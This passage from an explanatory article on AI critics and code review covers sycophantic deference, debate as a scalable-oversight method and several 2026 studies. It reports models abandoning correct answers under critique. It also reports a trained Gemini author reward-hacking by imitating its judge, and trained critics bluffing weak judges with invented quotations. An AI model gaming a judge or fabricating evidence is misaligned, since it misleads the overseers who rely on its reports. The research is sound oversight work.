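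A prompt can't improve both quantities because a model that has only its own answer and a confident peer's can't distinguish a peer who is right from one who is wrong. Instructions can make the model favour its own answer, but they can't identify the cases in which it should. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid a fixed preference. It tells the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name. Like the other prompts, it still improved one quantity at the expense of the other.

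Asking the model to reason through the question before answering did better on some subjects. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can often work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it had no reliable effect on either. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result a little, though a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On GPQA, whose questions these models usually got wrong on their own, reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other prompts did.

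The trade-off seems to come from a lack of evidence. If the model works out the answer correctly, it has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone else's claims. Running a test or looking up a source should help in the same way, and might also help with questions of fact, but Hussain and Nielbo did not test this.

### Hiding the author's identity and explanation

A critic can't be swayed by the author's identity if the prompt leaves it out. The evidence that this helps is indirect and comes from the code study. Four of the open models reported 7 to 17 percentage points fewer of the real faults when the prompt named the security expert than under the neutral prompt, which named no author.

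Hiding the author's name from the critic removes little useful information, because a program contains the same faults whoever wrote it. But GPT-5.2 caught 16 more of the faults when the code was attributed to an expert, so hiding the name would lose those detections along with the false alarms that came with them. A critic might also recognise the author's style without seeing a name. The researchers did not test hiding names as a remedy in a working review system.

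Hiding the author's explanation has a larger effect and a larger drawback. On factual questions, it prevented most of the damage that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning did to its judges' accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the same judges needed the reasoning. DeepSeek answered 478 of 500 correctly. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 163 of those 478 when it saw only the answers, and 9 when it also saw the reasoning. But it accepted 5 of the 22 wrong answers without the reasoning, compared with 16 with it. A critic that could solve the problems first would probably reject far fewer correct answers.

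Sometimes the explanation is the work itself, as in a proof, and hiding it would leave the critic with little to check. Hiding comments *about* the work, such as "I have checked this carefully", makes more sense than always hiding the author's reasoning. If the explanation might help, the critic can review the work first without it and then with it.

### Committing to a judgement first

A developer can have the critic write down its findings and verdict before showing it anyone else's opinion. Ni tested a version of this on 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. Ni had the model answer a question, then showed it a claim from another participant, with or without its own earlier reasoning in view.

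| What the model saw | Its earlier reasoning hidden | Its earlier reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after a bare wrong claim | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Right answers lost after a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a bare right claim | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Having a model commit to an answer before it saw a bare claim protected right answers very well. It also protected wrong answers, since a bare correction then worked less than a third as often. A model sometimes changed its answer even with no claim to consider, which explains part of that difference but not most of it.

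The last row is more encouraging. When the model could see its own reasoning, it was much more likely to accept a correction that came with an argument than one that didn't, which is roughly what a critic should do. By the same calculation as before, committing first helps when the critic is right in more than 69% of disagreements if people make only bare claims, but in more than 55% if they give arguments. Requiring anyone who disputes a finding to give a reason would therefore make committing first useful even when the critic is right less often. The remedy still wouldn't be safe, because false arguments overturned a fifth of the right answers.

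The same reasoning protected the right answers about as well when Ni presented it as another participant's solution. The protection therefore seems to come from having a worked solution to compare with the claim, not from the model sticking to its own work. If so, a critic might benefit in the same way from a reference solution or a calculation by a tool.

Recording the first judgement also helps readers, however the model behaves. If a critic fails a program and then passes it after reading the author's comments, a reader with both verdicts can ask why the verdict changed.

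### Telling the critic to be sceptical

Telling the critic to doubt the author is the easiest remedy, but also the one most likely to produce invented faults. Shahriar and colleagues compared a prompt that asked models to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines with one that asked them to identify possible violations. Asking for violations increased the share of real faults reported by an average of 16 points compared with the neutral prompt, but it also increased false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to identify violations instead of verifying compliance, the share of real faults it reported rose 17 points and the share of harmless functions it reported rose 23.

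This can still be worthwhile if someone will check each finding and a missed fault would do serious harm. It changes the balance between precision and recall, just as asking for a longer list of findings does.

Instructions that discourage false alarms can also make a critic miss real faults. When the prompt pointed out that false alarms delay a project, the share of real faults the models reported was 25 points lower than under the neutral prompt. A warning about security breaches barely changed their detection rate, perhaps because models already associate this task with that danger. A developer who wants fewer false alarms might do better to require a witness for each finding, which gives the critic something to check, than to warn it about false alarms.

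### Polite wording and giving way

A critic can be considerate without deferring. Compare two ways of telling the author of the Harbour Road note about the false inference:

> The risk per trip rose by a quarter. The note is right that injuries fell, but trips fell faster.

> The lanes may well have made the road safer, though some readers might also want to see the risk per trip.

Both are polite, but only the first says that the conclusion is wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of wording *receptive*, meaning that it acknowledges the other person's view and points of agreement without giving up the speaker's own conclusion.

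One study examined online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. When a model rewrote the replies to be more receptive, 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but they scored much higher on existing measures of "social sycophancy". Those measures count features such as validation and a positive tone, so a developer who used them on a critic could penalise it for being polite. In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated receptive rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to them.

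To measure deference, Isley and colleagues presented each dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral third-person account, and compared how much blame a model gave the person in each version. A score of 1 means the model always blamed the user less, 0 means it always blamed the user more, and a tie counts as half. A score of 0.5 means the model treats users and strangers alike on average.

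Asking models to change their tone also changed their judgements. Asking Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. Before the request, it went harder on users more often than it went easier on them, by 6 percentage points. Afterwards, it went easier on them more often, by 12 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

A two-step method mostly avoided this. Each model first wrote its reply as usual, then reworded it to be more receptive while keeping the original judgement. Both models became much more receptive, and their scores were 0.48 and 0.50, almost the same as before.

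Moral disputes differ greatly from code review, and this test covers only deference to the person telling the story. But the method is easy to apply to a critic. The critic can first decide on its findings and their severity, then reword them. Comparing the two versions will show whether the rewording dropped a finding or turned a serious fault into a suggestion.

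## How critiques are answered, checked and acted on

A critique may go back to the model that produced the work, to a second critic that checks the findings, to a judge that considers both sides, or to a person who decides what to change.

### How an author should treat a finding

The author should first try to reproduce the fault, then either accept the finding or rebut it with a reason. For example, the critic that found `longest_run` failing on `"abbb"` wrongly attributed the failure to the loop starting at the second character. After running the function to confirm the wrong result, the author can test that explanation by starting the loop at the first character. Python treats the last character of a string as the one "before" the first, so the changed function compares the two ends of the string. It still returns 1 for `"abbb"`, and it now returns 2 for `"aba"`, where the original correctly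 returned 1. The author should therefore accept the fault, reject the explanation and look for another cause.

A rebuttal should contain something that others can check, such as the note's own figure of 500,000 trips in the Harbour Road example. If the author can neither reproduce the fault nor refute the finding, it should leave the finding open for whoever makes the final decision, because changing the work on a suspicion can damage something that was right.

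### Authors that abandon correct work

Models often skip these checks. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested how models respond when a critic that doesn't know the right answer examines their reasoning. In one experiment, six older models solved school mathematics problems that came with a wrong hint. A critic checked whether each solution's steps supported its conclusion, and the model that wrote the solution then revised it.

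One problem asked how much the cost of a house, including fees, exceeded a $400,000 budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the author, correctly answered $9,500. The critic praised the calculation, then asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that the author had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but the author added one and changed its answer to $11,403. It could have rebutted the suggestion by rereading the problem.

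After polite critiques, the six models abandoned 88 right answers and corrected 49 wrong ones. After stern critiques, they abandoned 32 and corrected 46. The published critiques differ in content as well as tone, so these counts don't show that sternness itself helps. The stern ones typically point out a contradiction, such as a solution that adds 20 and 25 to get 45 but concludes 50, while several of the polite ones draw attention back to the wrong hint. The size of the benefit is also unclear, because the accuracy figures imply a net gain of about 124 right answers from stern critiques, but the counts of changed answers imply only 14.

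Chang and Geng isolated tone better in a second experiment, where five models judged whether short stories supported a causal claim. The polite and stern versions of each critique differed only in their introductions. After polite critiques, the models abandoned 19.3% of their right answers and corrected 25.2% of their wrong ones. After stern critiques, they abandoned 28.8% and corrected 30.7%. Sternness made the models change both right and wrong answers more often, and the net gain fell from 54 right answers to 39, out of 1,130 revisions in each condition.

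Whether critique helped depended on which model scored the answers. The table shows the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers abandoned, as scored by two judge models on the same responses.

| Author | Net gain, judged by GPT-4o | Net gain, judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
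| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Critique helped four of the five author models according to GPT-4o's scores, but only one according to GPT-5.2's. Chang and Geng conclude that a weak judge can hide an author model's tendency to give way to critique. The scores may also differ because GPT-4o was the study's default critic. If it wrote these critiques, it would tend to approve revisions that followed its own mistaken advice. A stronger judge can be wrong too, so a developer who wants to know whether critique improves the work should measure this on tasks whose answers can be checked independently.

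In a related test on causal questions, authors also failed to fix between 48% and 55% of the errors that the critic detected. Sometimes the revision acknowledged the mistake and then repeated it in different words. This was partly because the critic often detected an error but misidentified it. For example, only a third of its diagnoses of selection bias were correct. An author that follows a wrong diagnosis may change the wrong part of the argument.

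### A second critic: Anthropic's Code Review

One way to protect authors from mistaken findings is to have another critic check them first. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a service that does this for pull requests. A review has four main steps:

1. Several agents examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem.
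2. A verification step checks each candidate finding against what the code actually does, and discards those that seem to be false alarms.
3. The service merges duplicates, since two agents may report the same bug.
4. It ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines, with a summary.

Suppose the searching agents report 20 distinct candidate bugs, 8 of them real, and in the second step the checker keeps 7 of the real ones and 2 of the 12 false ones. Precision rises from 8/20 (40%) to 7/9 (78%), but the checker discards one real bug. It also can't recover a bug that none of the agents reported, so this design works best when the searching agents report even the candidates they doubt.

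Confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one, but the model checking the report may share the misconceptions of the models that made it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a user who objected that Claude would be reviewing code Claude had written. The same concern applies when Claude checks Claude's findings. Running the code protects against shared misconceptions better than asking the same model again.

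Anthropic reports that 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced the service, and 54% do now. This increase was one of the aims, because engineers were producing code faster than colleagues could read it carefully. The service found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. The figures don't measure how many of the comments were right or how many bugs the service missed.

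Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The false-alarm rate may be higher, because an unmarked finding may still be wrong. Anthropic doesn't explain how its engineers marked findings during the internal trial. In the public service, each comment has optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A programmer can dismiss a false alarm without rating it, and rating it doesn't change the pull request. If 160 of 1,000 findings were false and programmers marked one in twenty of those, they would mark 8 findings, or 0.8%, although the true false-alarm rate would be 16%.

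Programmers may also fail to recognise a false alarm, as the engineers who judged OpenAI's reviewer sometimes did. To measure the rate properly, Anthropic would need to have people investigate a random sample of findings, including those nobody marked.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. That may be reasonable for a change that could break an important service, but it is expensive for routine changes. The review service doesn't approve pull requests, so a person still has to decide whether to accept the change.

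### Debate before a judge

In Anthropic's service, the author has no chance to answer a finding before the service posts it. In debate, each side attacks the other's case and a judge decides between them. The protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 works as follows:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
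4. A judge, who may know much less than they do, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports in advance or read every argument about every destination, because each model picked the objection most damaging to the other.

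The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model trained to win should give an honest answer, because its opponent would expose a false one. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

They used ideas from computer science to show how much a limited judge might achieve. Let H be a judge that can check only things that take a reasonable amount of time. If an author supplies an answer *x* to a question *q* and a critic then raises an objection *y*, the author should win when

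∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*).

This means there is an answer such that, for every objection the critic raises, the judge still accepts the answer. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took impractically long.

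For example, suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. The judge can't count them, so the model must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the model divides it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that number is prime.

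Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. Real models don't play perfectly, and many disputes don't divide neatly into steps a judge can check.

### Tests of debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test in which models debated the right answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and quotations that software had checked against the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and others had no help.

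| Judge's help | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably find most convincing. This made judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised them, because there was no opponent to expose a persuasive falsehood.

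Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence about a story it couldn't read. Debate helps less reliably when the judge can see everything the debaters can, as is usual in code review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this situation with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong author wrote an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this judge with one that heard only the author's defence.

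Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge often just summarised the arguments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers examined when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before using a critic, a developer can test whether it recognises right and wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims.

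The best recent evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its answers included text that imitated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

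With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the author was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. An author trained with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, people would not want to read the critiques this training produced. The critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they were rewarded more for objecting, and late in training they rarely conceded. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the author's solution. Training against a critic can therefore improve the author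 even if the critic's findings become less trustworthy.

The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in the group with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. Its final accuracy is also not very high for a choice between two options.

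Results for model judges in the same study were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance. These judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

A weak judge may do better when advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of reasoning than to choose between two skilled opponents. But if both advisers make the same mistake, working through their disagreement won't reveal it.

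### What a reply adds to a single critique

Debate takes more computation than a single critique because the author replies and the critic may answer again. Elasky and colleagues found that these extra statements did not improve the judge's accuracy. In the three pairs where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and judges gave the same verdict with and without the extra statements in 94% to 99% of cases.

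In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no advantage in letting the author reply to the critic during training. Replies did help after they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. An author trained with replies under this weaker judge was nearly as accurate as one trained without replies under the normal judge.

If a critic claims that the Harbour Road note lacks a figure for earlier trips, a judge who can read the note will find the figure without help, but one who doesn't look, or can't, needs the author to point it out. A reply can also introduce evidence that neither the work nor the critique contains, as the reply about expedited passports does. In the experiments with code and puzzles, the judge had the whole problem, so the results may understate the value of replies when each side knows something different.

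For most reviews of programs, a sensible default is one independent critique and a judge that checks it. A developer can add a reply for findings the judge can't settle.

### People who read critiques

When a person makes the final decision, a critique can help by pointing to a fault that is easy to confirm. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a service looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The problem was obvious once the reviewer pointed it out, but the engineer reported that they wouldn't have found it alone. Other findings are much harder to confirm, and the reader may simply trust the critic.

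Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured what happens when that trust is misplaced. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, then discussed them with GPT-4o. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, which resembled a critique when it opposed the person's first answer.

In the 223 sessions of that kind, when the adviser was right and the person was wrong, the person changed to the right answer 74.7% of the time. When the adviser was wrong and the person was right, only 49.3% of people kept their right answer. People could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones only to some extent.

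The overall effect depends on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with the reader. If that share is *a*, the change in the share of right answers is

0.747*a* − 0.507(1 − *a*),

which is positive when *a* is above about 40%. In these sessions the adviser was right in only 37% of disagreements. It corrected 62 answers and spoiled 71, so accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. If people responded in the same way to a critic that was right in 80 of 100 disagreements, it would correct about 60 answers and spoil 10. Relying on a critic can thus be worthwhile even though people don't resist its mistakes well, provided that the critic is accurate on the kind of work they are reviewing.

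Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when people heard both sides in a debate, whereas it went from 61.4% to 60.0% across all the single-adviser sessions. People whose general views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right.

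People are most easily misled when they are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people had little confidence in their first answer, models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for a truth. People who were confident of the truth resisted falsehoods better. But only 21% of first answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Telling readers to trust themselves when they feel sure would therefore also leave many mistakes uncorrected.

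Human reviewers don't always remove a critic's false alarms. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts left some in. Asking the critic for checkable evidence with each finding gives readers something to rely on besides their own confidence.

### When to stop

A developer can repeat the cycle of critique and revision several times. The first rounds tend to remove the faults that are easiest to find, which leaves fewer real faults for later rounds. The critic may still raise as many false alarms as before, especially if its instructions imply that something must be wrong.

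Suppose a program starts with eight faults. In each round, the critic finds half of the remaining faults and raises two false alarms. The author repairs every real fault the critic finds but also acts on the false alarms, and each of these unnecessary changes has a one-in-four chance of creating a new fault. Each round therefore introduces half a new fault on average.

| Round | Faults before | Real findings | False alarms | Precision | Faults after |
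|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 67% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2 | 53% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2 | 41% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 32% | 1.4 |

The first round removes a net 3.5 faults, and the fourth removes fewer than half a fault. In general, if the critic finds a share *r* of the faults and the author introduces *b* new ones per round, another round helps only while the number of faults is above *b*/*r*. Here that is 0.5/0.5, or one fault, so more rounds will never bring the average below one, and a program that started with no faults will get worse. If the author reproduces each fault before changing anything, *b* is lower and further rounds are safer.

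In practice, nobody knows how many faults remain, so a stopping rule has to use something observable. Anthropic suggests that users set its review service to report only important findings after the first review of a pull request. Otherwise, a small fix might go through seven rounds of comments about style. Anthropic gives no measurements of how well this works. A fixed limit on rounds or spending also prevents endless review, but reaching the limit doesn't mean that the work is sound.

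Agreement among critics is a poor signal to stop. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models voted on answers and then debated them. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so the votes no longer distinguished wrong decisions from right ones. Before the debate, a rule that reconsidered only close votes had raised accuracy by 0.69 percentage points, and every change it made was correct. After one round of debate, there were no close votes left to reconsider. Most of the unanimity would have formed even if the models had not seen one another's opinions, so it is even weaker evidence that the debate had settled anything. A developer who uses several critics should therefore save the critics' verdicts before any discussion and give the disputed cases more attention.

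Irving and colleagues also warn against stopping as soon as the judge feels sure. In the holiday example, the judge might have been sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. The researchers would instead end the debate when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. This works only if the debaters are good at recognising when they have lost, but the trained critics at Google DeepMind had learned not to concede.

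Chang and Geng propose rules for ending a discussion between two models based on evidence as well as agreement. Their system measures how far apart the models' answers are and how many of the same passages they cite. If the answers converge while the shared evidence shrinks, the system takes this as a sign that one model is giving in to the other and continues the discussion. It accepts an agreement only if the reasoning also scores well enough. If both models still argue well but disagree after at most five rounds, the system reports the points of disagreement, the missing evidence and the question that would settle the matter.

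In a review of the Harbour Road note, the author might argue that the fall in injuries is probably real, and the critic might answer that one hospital's figures are missing. Neither can prove the other wrong from the city's report, so further argument won't settle it. It would be more useful to give the editor the hospital's name and ask them to get its figures before publishing the note.
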